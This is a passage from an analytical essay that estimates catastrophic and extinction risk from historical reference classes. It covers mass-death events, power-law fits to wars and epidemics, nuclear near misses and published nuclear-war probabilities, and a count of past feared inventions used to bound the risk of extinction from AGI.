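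Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues think that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they concede that this view relies far more on speculation. They base part of their case on a remark by John F. Kennedy about the odds of nuclear war. Ord, one of the colleagues, estimates the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Even under the loosest bound, natural extinction could account for at most 0.7 percentage points of that. The other 16 points must come from dangers that humans have created or made worse, or from natural disasters that would ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

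## Wars, plagues and famines that killed a share of humanity

Mass-death events include wars as well as plagues and famines, so they cover some of the human-made dangers that the survival record leaves out. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counted them in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023). He collected death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each toll by the world's population when the event began. An event made his strict list if it killed at least 1% of humanity and lasted less than ten years. Seventeen events did, 11 of them since 1500, which is a base rate of about 2% a year. His draft of the essay, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives figures for all 17. These are the 11:

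| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 11 million | 1.2% |
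| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 17 million | 1.2% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% |

The six older events are the Qin wars of unification in China, the Plague of Justinian, the An Lushan rebellion, two famines of the early fourteenth century and the Black Death.

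### How much the count depends on its rules

Eight of the 11 events killed less than 1.5% of humanity, and their tolls aren't known precisely enough to be sure they reached the 1% threshold. If every toll were a third lower, only three events would qualify and the rate would fall to about 0.6% a year. Published estimates for the Spanish flu range from 20 million to 100 million deaths, or 1.1% to 5.4% of the people then alive. Steinhardt's working notes include an alternative toll of 18 million for the First World War, which would put it just below the threshold. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961, with a toll of 29 million, also falls just below it.

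The time limit also excludes slower catastrophes. The Mongol conquests killed about 9% of humanity, according to the notes, but took two centuries. The Taiping Rebellion killed about 2% over 14 years. Excluding them is reasonable when studying sudden catastrophes, though a slow collapse could also end in extinction.

Then there is the starting date. The table below applies Steinhardt's rules to different stretches of history, each ending in 2023.

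| Count starts in | Events | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 BCE | 17 | 0.75% | 53% |
| 1300 | 14 | 1.9% | 86% |
| 1500 | 11 | 2.1% | 88% |
| 1900 | 4 | 3.3% | 96% |
| 1946 | 0 | 1.3% (rule of succession) | 56% |

The first row is probably too low. Steinhardt found that recorded catastrophes of every category become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines follow this pattern, although better technology should have made them rarer, so he suspects many early disasters went unrecorded.

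The last row is harder to judge. Steinhardt's broader list of 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity includes nine famines and five major wars from the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each from the second half. He thinks the improvement in food supply may last but is less sure about the decline in war.

Steinhardt also considers whether to treat each calendar year or each doubling of the world economy as a trial. The economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries, so if each doubling were a trial, the two periods should contain similar numbers of catastrophes. If each year were a trial, the earlier period should contain about 15 times as many. His strict list has 12 in the earlier period and 4 since, a ratio of three to one. Missing early records could explain why the ratio is below 15 but not why it is above one,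 so years look like the better choice.

### Events that killed a tenth of humanity

No event since 1500 has killed 10% of the world's people. Steinhardt estimated the rate of such events from a curve based on events that killed at least 1%. He found that an event ten times as deadly is roughly ten times as rare, which puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% at 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one is 5% over 25 years and 18% over a century.

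Only two events on the list are large enough to test this directly: the Black Death, which killed 27% of humanity, and the Plague of Justinian, which killed 15%. Two events since 230 BCE is a rate of 0.09% a year, about half the curve's figure. The Plague of Justinian may not be large enough either, because *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) puts its death toll at 25 million instead of Steinhardt's 39 million. The paper describes that as over 10% of humanity, but with Steinhardt's population figure it would be 9.6%.

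Steinhardt also looked at the extinction of other species, mainly to learn how extinctions happen. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. A disease that kills too many hosts has trouble spreading. The exceptions tend to involve a newcomer the victims haven't adapted to, a natural disaster, or habitat destruction. He also notes that extinction rates have varied by a factor of ten over time, which is a reason not to treat any historical average as fixed.

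He concludes that large natural events, unfamiliar self-replicating organisms and coordinated groups of humans caused most of the disasters in both classes. From the historical record, he estimates a 5% chance of a 10% death toll within 25 years. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to that chance, a figure based on his own judgement, because AI systems can copy themselves and could learn to coordinate.

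### Extending the curve to eight billion deaths

No event in the class killed everyone, so estimating the chance of extinction requires extending the curve beyond the data, which Steinhardt's essay doesn't do. If events that kill 1% of humanity have a 2% chance of happening each year, events that kill everyone should have a 0.02% chance each year, or about 2% per century.

The annual risk of human extinction can't have been 0.02% for most of human history, because that rate implies 40 expected extinctions in 200,000 years. Either mass-death events were far rarer in prehistory, or their frequency drops sharply somewhere before the death toll reaches 100% of humanity.

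Steinhardt's curve is a power law, a distribution in which each doubling of an event's size divides its frequency by the same amount. Very large events are much more common under a power law than under the bell curve that describes human height. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

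Clauset, a computer scientist, was testing a claim by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English pioneer of weather forecasting who also studied war. Richardson thought that wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset used a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a power law fitted well:

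P(X ≥ x) = (x / 7,061)^−(α−1), with α = 1.53 ± 0.07

Here X is the number of battle deaths in a war above the threshold, and α is the exponent. With α at 1.53, a war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times as rare. Clauset estimated a 43% chance per century of another war at least as large as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths.

Eight billion battle deaths is 1.13 million times the threshold. By the same formula, the chance that a war past the threshold kills that many is 1.13 million raised to the power −0.53, or 0.00062. Only 51 of the 95 wars passed the threshold, which lowers the chance to 0.00033 per war, or about 1 in 3,000. At 52 wars per century, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1.7%. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller got nearly the same chance per war, 3 in 10,000, from his own fit, according to *Can a war cause human extinction*, a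 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The result is very sensitive to α. Published values of α for war deaths range from 1.35 to 1.74. Only α varies in the table.

| α | Chance per war of 8 billion battle deaths | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 (lowest published) | 1 in 245 | 19% |
| 1.46 (Clauset, minus his margin) | 1 in 1,100 | 4.5% |
| 1.53 (Clauset) | 1 in 3,000 | 1.7% |
| 1.60 (Clauset, plus his margin) | 1 in 8,000 | 0.65% |
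| 1.74 (highest published) | 1 in 56,000 | 0.09% |

Clauset's own margin of error moves the answer by a factor of seven, and the full published range moves it by about 200.

Even if α were measured perfectly, we would still have no data on wars larger than the Second World War, and this is the larger problem. With any α below 2, the formula implies that the average war has infinitely many deaths. There are only about eight billion people, so the true curve has to bend somewhere, but we can't tell where from the record. If it follows Clauset's fit up to the size of the Second World War and then steepens to an α of 2, the chance per century of eight billion battle deaths falls from 1.7% to 0.1%, and no war on record contradicts this. Clauset and two colleagues had already found in 2009 that a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually thins out faster, was also a plausible fit for war sizes.

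The formula's estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out civilian deaths. Total deaths in the Second World War, including civilians, were about four times Clauset's battle-death figure. At that ratio, 1.9 billion battle deaths would mean eight billion total deaths, and the 1.7% would rise to 3.7%.

Clauset published a forecast for a war with one billion battle deaths. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports a median wait of 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that such a war comes within 400 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 11,000.

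All of this assumes that the risk of war hasn't changed since 1823. Clauset counted only five large wars (26,625 battle deaths or more) from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before that. But when he simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least that long and that peaceful. He estimated that the lull would have to last about another century to be good statistical evidence of a real change. The war record therefore gives little reason to count only the wars since 1945, though it doesn't rule out a modest decline in risk.

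### Epidemics and biological weapons

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar analysis to disease. Its dataset covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which have a known duration and death toll. It ends in 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments changed the course of later epidemics. Intensity is defined as the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year. The tail again followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Clauset's α−1. This means that epidemics at least ten times as intense are about a fifth as common.

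Unlike Clauset, they let the number of outbreaks vary over time. An epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu should come every 181 years at the outbreak rate around 1918, but every 877 years at the rate for 2000–2019. Both estimates use the same curve, and they differ fivefold because they count outbreaks over different twenty-year periods.

Marani and colleagues originally estimated 400 years for the recent period, but a 2023 correction more than doubled that figure. The correction also lowered the paper's best-known result from 38% to 17%. This is the chance, over a hundred-year lifetime, of living through an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and other countermeasures.

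In a conference abstract from before the correction, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, assuming a vaccine takes a year to arrive. They expected one at least every 12,000 years. Extending the corrected curve to an epidemic that kills half of humanity in one year gives one roughly every 21,000 years, or a probability of about 0.5% per century. No epidemic in their data was close to that size.

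Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used power laws to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism suggested an exponent of 0.5, so they put the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people at (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction, for instance through the breakdown of society. The resulting extinction risk is 1.4 in a million per year, or 0.014% per century.

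For biological warfare, they used an exponent of 0.41 from a list of 97 wars, with a new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would account for a tenth of the wars that killed more than five billion people, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gave an extinction risk of 5 in 10 million a year, or 0.005% per century.

Both calculations use one death as the minimum for an event, which causes errors in opposite directions. Only 1 of the 42 bioterrorism incidents cited killed anyone, so the terrorism figure is probably too high. Lists of wars between states normally start at 1,000 deaths, and correcting for this would multiply the warfare figure by about 17.

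Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their models first guesses, useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. They warn that historical data leave out what they consider the main future danger, technology that makes advanced biological weapons easy to build. They cite a 2008 survey of conference participants whose median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. That is a yearly risk about 150 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own figure for terrorism.

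### Whether extinction is only a larger catastrophe

All these extrapolations assume that the processes that make some wars and plagues larger than others would continue until nobody was left. There is good reason to doubt this. Armies need food, fuel and recruits, which would be hard to find after a war had killed most of humanity. A disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that there is often an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how easily it spreads. But they also cite a rat species on Christmas Island that disease wiped out, and Native American peoples who lost most of their population to European diseases. Some people survived even among the Western Abenaki, who lost 98% of their population.

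A death toll equal to the world's population may not mean extinction either. *Can a war cause human extinction* gives the example of a war that kills eight billion people over a hundred years. Births would continue throughout, so billions of people could still be alive at the end.

These objections are strong enough that the 1.7% for war shouldn't count as an estimate of extinction risk. But the class remains useful if one splits the problem in two:

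chance of extinction = chance of a mass-death event × chance that it leads to extinction

History provides some evidence about the first factor and almost none about the second. None of Steinhardt's 17 events led to extinction. The rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 19 chance of doing so, but that number depends more on Laplace's prior than on evidence about such events. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a one in ten chance of extinction for events that kill more than five billion people.

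The first factor still sets an upper limit on the probability of sudden extinction, because any event that killed everyone within a decade would also have killed at least 10% of humanity. On Steinhardt's curve, that limit is 18% per century, provided the future resembles the past. Ord's 1 in 6 is only just below it, although his figure also covers slower catastrophes and ones that leave survivors. If sudden mass death were the only route to existential catastrophe, about nine in ten events that killed at least 10% of humanity would have to end in existential catastrophe to produce his figure, and neither of the two on record did. A defender of the figure would have to argue that new technologies have made such events more frequent or much harder to survive, or that the main danger lies in catastrophes that don't begin with mass death.

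## Near misses with nuclear weapons

Only one war has involved the use of nuclear weapons, and only one side had them. One nuclear war in the 72 years before 2018 gives a base rate of about 1.4% a year. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) warn against using this rate, partly because the United States could bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki without fear of nuclear retaliation. But excluding that war leaves no nuclear wars in the record.

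Near misses give the estimator more to count. Each false alarm that officers recognise in time, and each crisis that leaders settle, is a trial in which a nuclear war could have started. The method multiplies two numbers:

yearly rate of nuclear war = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a war

### Sixty incidents and a borrowed ratio

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents from 1945 to 2018, perhaps the largest list of its kind. The two main groups are incidents in which a state might knowingly have struck first during a war or crisis, and incidents in which a state might have launched its weapons because it mistakenly believed it was already under attack. In 1979, for example, a technician at the American air defence command loaded a training tape of an attack into a working computer. In 1995, the Russians saw a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an incoming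 missile.

Sixty incidents in 73 years is a rate of 0.82 a year. To estimate the number of near misses per accident, a LessWrong post, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, uses accident records from other industries. Studies of several industries found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. Other surveys found 300 or 600, and one that counted unplanned maintenance found 3,000. The post attributes the spread to differences between industries and definitions of a near miss.

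With 0.82 near misses a year and a constant risk of war, the borrowed ratios give these results:

| Wars per near miss | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 56% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1 in 600 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

Baum and colleagues declined to compute any probability from their list, because it would take considerable guesswork and the answer would probably be badly wrong.

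The nuclear record can't show which ratio is right, because the absence of a nuclear war is unsurprising under either. If one near miss in 100 led to war, there would still be a 55% chance of 60 incidents passing without a war. If one in 3,000 did, the chance would be 98%.

The larger difficulty is that the count and the ratio have to use the same definition of a near miss. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counts only two crises as worth considering, those of 1962 and 1983. Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, counts ten accidental incidents. The Pentagon recognises 32 "Broken Arrows", its name for the worst accidents with its own weapons, according to the *Introduction* to a collection of articles on near misses. The list of 60 is broader still. It includes the Falklands War of 1982, because two British carriers sailed with nuclear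 depth charges aboard, and the Second World War.

A ratio of 1 in 3,000 might suit a count of every faulty component in every warning station. Applying it to 60 incidents that historians thought worth recording probably makes war look too unlikely. The 1 in 100 ratio is a better match only in that it comes from events roughly as serious as those incidents, but those events happened in workplaces where nobody was trying to deter an enemy.

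The 60 incidents aren't independent trials either. At least four happened during the Cuban missile crisis, including a satellite that looked like a missile heading for Florida and an intruder alarm that mistakenly sounded as a launch alarm. A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, when officers already expect an attack. A few of the incidents may therefore have carried most of the risk, and an average over all 60 would hide this.

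### How close the Cuban missile crisis came

The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles on the island. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who applies risk analysis to nuclear war, collects American participants' estimates of the danger. President Kennedy, as quoted by his speechwriter, put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said that he and his colleagues "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

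Kennedy was talking about war in general, which may explain part of the difference. But his estimate was still 33 to 50 times Bundy's, even though the two men had attended the same meetings.

Neither knew at the time that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. Kennedy and nearly all his advisers had at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later said that the Soviet troops would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against the invaders. That is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, although it doesn't show how likely Kennedy was to order the invasion.

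The Americans also didn't know that some Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. In an account published in 2002, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, published in 2007, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but Savitsky never wanted to fire the torpedo, and the submarine was never close to launching it.

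Hellman puts the chance that the crew would have used the torpedo at about 25% if the first account is correct, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. In the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear close calls*, Janos Kramar also estimates about 25%, but counts two of three officers in favour. According to the 2007 account, no officer was in favour.

Hellman uses the same reasoning for a 1999 confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American general's order that might have led to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50% as a rough first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed, based on a reference class of two generals, one of whom thought the risk worth taking.

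Experts disagree just as sharply about the record as a whole. A 2014 report by Patricia Lewis and three co-authors argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none has come close since the Second World War. Baum and colleagues cite both, and because of this disagreement they did not try to rate how close the incidents on their list came to nuclear war.

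The result could depend on which estimate of the risk of war is used for the Cuban missile crisis. If 1 in 100 near misses leads to war, the expected number of wars across all 60 incidents is 0.6. By Kennedy's odds, the Cuban crisis alone accounts for 0.33 to 0.5 of that total, which leaves at most 0.27 for the other 59 incidents. By Bundy's odds, it accounts for 0.01.

### Published estimates of the yearly risk

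Hellman's first estimate, from 2008, avoided a general ratio by dividing one route to war into four steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba, a rate of 0.06 a year. One of the three became a crisis. He had no record for the last two steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and the escalation to full-scale war, so he gave each a chance of 10% to 50%:

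0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year

Hellman described the result as a lower bound because it covers only one route to war. He compared the danger to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. But Baum and colleagues point out that three events are a very small sample. With slightly different luck, there could have been one or five.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. In the American procedure, an alarm automatically triggers a conference of officers, who can pass it to a second conference, which can pass it to a third that briefs the president. In the model, the yearly rate of war is the yearly rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance of passing each stage and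 the chance that the president then orders a launch. The model treats crises separately from calm periods, and ordinary alarms separately from a terrorist nuclear explosion that a government blames on its rival.

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The interval is wide in large part because they had few public figures on how often the conferences met, and because no false alarm has ever led to a launch. Graves adds that the risk can't have been a constant 7% a year since 1949, because that would have meant a 99% chance of nuclear war by 2019.

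Graves counted two crises 21 years apart, followed by 36 years without another, so he estimated one crisis every 57 years. He multiplied that rate by a roughly 30% to 60% chance that each crisis would have become a nuclear war. He reports an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years, but his inputs give about 27%, and his paper doesn't explain the difference. Those inputs imply a yearly risk of 0.8%, the same as 60 incidents with a 1% chance each.

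Wildeford's estimate is lower. He puts the chance of another accidental incident between 2022 and 2032 at 28%, and the chance that any given incident leads to a nuclear exchange with at least one death at 5%. Together these give about a 2% chance of an accidental exchange during the decade. He arrives at 6% after including deliberate attacks and averaging in other forecasts.

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, written by Luisa Rodriguez in 2019, combined the historical record with expert surveys and forecasts to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war at 1.1% overall and 0.38% between the United States and Russia. In one of the surveys, from 2005, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, which was also the more likely outcome under that forecast.

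More recently, Hellman has replaced his chain of steps with an argument by elimination. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he argues that a 10% annual risk of nuclear war must be too high, because the chance of going sixty years without a war would then be less than 1 in 500. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. That leaves 1%, by which he means anything from 0.3% to 3%.

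The upper limit is sound because it comes from a record that everyone accepts. The lower limit is much weaker. Hellman argues that one major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and he expects at least one of those to end in nuclear war. That expectation depends on the disputed odds that the Cuban crisis would have led to war. One such crisis every 66 years gives an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.8% with Kennedy's odds, but 0.015% with Bundy's, which is well below Hellman's lower limit. He reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled agree with both limits, but this shows only that the limits seem plausible to them.

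The table puts these estimates on the same scale. The last column assumes that the yearly rate stays constant for a century.

| Estimate | Event | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | full-scale war after a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) | 59% (2–99.9%) |
| Graves, from his inputs | nuclear war and nuclear winter | 0.8% | 54% |
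| Rethink Priorities | any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
| Wildeford | accidental exchange with at least one death | 0.2% | 15% |
| Hellman, by elimination | full-scale war | 1% (0.3–3%) | 63% (26–95%) |

Several of the estimates fall near 1% a year, but their agreement is weaker support for that figure than it appears, because they describe different events and share much of their evidence. Nearly all of them draw on the Cuban missile crisis, and Rodriguez includes the Barrett estimate in her discussion of the historical evidence. The rule of succession also gives a risk of about 1% a year after seven or eight decades without a nuclear war, without using any data on near misses.

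The estimates may also go out of date quickly. In October 2022, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from 1.1% a year to 17%. The war continued for at least three more years without nuclear use, but even if his wartime estimate was right, there was a 58% chance of three years without it.

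In *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a committee convened by the US National Academies reviewed the methods behind such figures and declined to offer one of its own. It accepted that past near misses can supply some statistical information, but only with expert judgement to fill the gaps. The committee thought a single number for the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance" and saw more use in comparing how different policies would change the risk.

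The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how the US government analyzes these risks in practice. For nuclear war, the agencies and officials who briefed the committee mostly described intelligence assessments, war games and tabletop exercises. The report's summary does not list counting near misses among the methods.

### Whether near misses show fragility or working safeguards

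Hellman defends the use of near misses with the example of Concorde. Before July 2000 the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal crash, so by its record it was the safest plane in the world. Then a tyre burst on the runway, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of tyres on ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps had already happened repeatedly, and an analyst could have estimated the probabilities of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

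A January 2026 safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers similarly describes near misses as signs of problems in a plant's safety systems that could lead to something worse. But it also treats an active reporting system as a sign of a good safety culture, so a plant with many reported near misses may be safer than one with few.

Rodriguez noticed that in many of the false alarms on the list of 60, staff looked for other evidence of an attack, found none and concluded that the equipment was at fault. She takes this as very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Simon Beard, writing for CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, also observes that "cool heads tend to prevail", but he regards near misses as a systemic feature of nuclear weapons, not freak accidents.

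A warning centre checks one sensor against another because sensors fail. When this check catches a false alarm, the incident is mostly evidence about the first sensor. The Concorde punctures differ from these false alarms because nothing on the aircraft was designed to catch a burst tyre before it damaged the tank.

Other incidents do point to fragility because the safeguards themselves failed. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs completed three of its four arming steps. According to an official report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. But an accidental explosion there would have led to war only if someone had mistaken it for an attack.

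The number of near misses can't settle how likely nuclear war is. Suppose an estimator uses only the nuclear record to work out how often a near miss leads to war. After 59 near misses without a war (leaving out the Second World War), the rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 61 chance of leading to war. At 59 near misses in 73 years, that is 1.3% a year. Applying the rule directly to 73 years without a nuclear war gives 1 in 75 for the next year, which is also 1.3%.

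The agreement is not a coincidence. With n near misses in 73 years, the calculation is

(n/73) × 1/(n+2)

and n almost cancels. Twice as many near misses means twice as many chances for war, but it also means that people have stopped twice as many incidents before they became wars. Near misses therefore improve on a simple count of years only when there is independent evidence of how close they came. For the most important incidents, that is exactly what historians dispute.

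### Secrecy and changing procedures

Governments have good reasons to hide their near misses. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author guesses that only about one in ten nuclear near misses is publicly known, which would mean 600 incidents since 1945. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, we would expect six nuclear wars by 2018, and the chance of none would have been about 1 in 400. Anyone who accepts that there were so many incidents therefore has to accept that the risk from each was lower than 1 in 100.

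Secrecy distorts comparisons between countries and between decades. Readers of Wildeford's post pointed out that six of his ten incidents involved the United States alone, three involved the Soviet Union or Russia, and one involved both. None involved the other seven nuclear-armed states. American archives are much more open than Chinese or Pakistani ones, but even there, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought the close calls he found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". Incidents also happen in other nuclear-armed states. In March 2022, for example, a fault during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan.

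Wildeford's main claim is that the risk has fallen. He found no accidental incidents since 1995, but some from the late 1990s onwards may still be secret, because the United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years. He also has reasons that don't depend on the count. Many old false alarms came from computers that mistook weather or other harmless events for missiles, and detection has improved. The world's stock of nuclear weapons has also fallen, from more than 63,000 to fewer than 14,000.

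Other changes have probably increased the danger. One reader argued that China's move towards launching on warning, before any enemy missile lands, would raise the risk of an accident by at least half. Rodriguez notes that digital systems may make fewer errors but are more exposed to cyberattack. The National Academies committee could not tell whether the overall risk was rising or falling.

Barrett and colleagues dealt with this problem by using a narrower class. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, they assume that the warning systems and launch procedures they model have been in place only since about 1975. This avoids mixing modern procedures with those of the 1950s, but it excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis. The public figures they found on American alarm conferences also cover only 1977 to 1983. John Smith's doctor faced the same trade-off between a close match and a large sample.

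### From nuclear war to extinction

Even a reliable estimate of the chance of nuclear war would not give the chance of extinction. Some of the wars in the table above could kill as few as one person. Graves cites a far worse case from Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who claims that smoke from a war between the major powers would almost certainly block enough sunlight to starve 98% of humanity. That would leave about 160 million people alive. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* accepts that such a war would be a global catastrophe but denies that it is an existential risk.

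No near miss provides evidence about how likely a nuclear war is to cause extinction or permanent collapse, so estimates come from opinion. The 2008 conference survey that supplied the 2% figure for engineered pandemics also asked about nuclear war. Rodriguez converts the answers to a yearly chance of 0.39% for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people and 0.011% for one that causes extinction, which is about 1/35 as likely. The 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong implies a much lower share. It gave a chance per century of 5% for a nuclear war that could set off a permanent collapse and 0.005% for one that ended in permanent collapse or the death of everyone, a ratio of 1 in 1,000.

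Here is the chance per century of a nuclear war with one of these final outcomes, using the 60 incidents and the highest and lowest borrowed ratios:

| | 1 in 35 wars | 1 in 1,000 wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 war per 100 near misses | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 1 war per 3,000 near misses | 0.08% | 0.003% |

The highest figure is about 850 times the lowest, although all four are based on the same list of incidents. Uncertainty about what would follow a nuclear war contributes almost as much to that range as uncertainty about whether one will happen. Even the highest figure, which depends on the more pessimistic assumption at both steps, is only about a seventh of Ord's 1 in 6.

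## Technologies once feared to be catastrophic

An observer could have feared that nuclear weapons, like many other inventions, would end humanity. No invention has done so, and that record offers a way to estimate the danger from the next one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) used it to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, causes human extinction. He treats each threatening invention as a trial and AGI as the next trial.

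Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could tell a story about that ended in something like extinction. None had caused such a catastrophe, so he applied the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 1/(2n+2) after n trials, and counted the trials in three ways. The first counts every invention on the list. The second groups the inventions into broad categories, apparently so that a device and its later replacement don't count twice. For the third, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies would have worried him.

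His paper reports only the resulting rates, but the formula implies the number of trials behind each one.

| What counts as a trial | Implied number | Jeffreys estimate | Highest rate that leaves a 1% chance of no extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad category | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| A single invention | 91 | 0.5% | 5% |
| An invention, with the number inferred from today's technologies | 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

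The last column is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). If each of the ten categories had carried a 37% risk, the chance of surviving all ten would have been 0.63^10, or 1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew the same kind of upper bound from the survival record, with a different cut-off. Freitas-Groff labels these rates the "99th percentile", but here too the cut-off is not the chance that the true rate is above the bound. With the Jeffreys prior and ten trials without a catastrophe, there is a 1% chance that the true rate is above 28%, not 37%.

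Every row has zero extinctions, so the elevenfold spread in the Jeffreys estimates comes entirely from how one counts inventions, and no fact about dynamite and TNT determines whether they count as one trial or two.

Estimates based on counting categories and counting inventions differ less for a whole century than for a single invention. Suppose the next hundred years bring one new category containing nine inventions, about the average size in Freitas-Groff's list. Counting by category gives a 4.5% risk, while counting by invention gives a combined risk of 4.6% for nine more after the first 91. For AGI, the choice between 4.5% and 0.5% depends on whether it is a new category or one more invention in an old one, such as computing. A new category seems the better description, which favours the higher figure.

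Freitas-Groff thinks the Jeffreys estimates are too high and suggests treating them as an upper bound. Like Laplace's prior, the Jeffreys prior gives the first trial an even chance of ending in extinction, and ten trials without extinction are too few to outweigh that. He gives this class much less weight than some other classes when he combines them.

The estimates in the table cover the first ten years after an invention. Those for the first fifty years are slightly higher (5%, 0.6% and 6.3%), apparently because fewer inventions are old enough to count.

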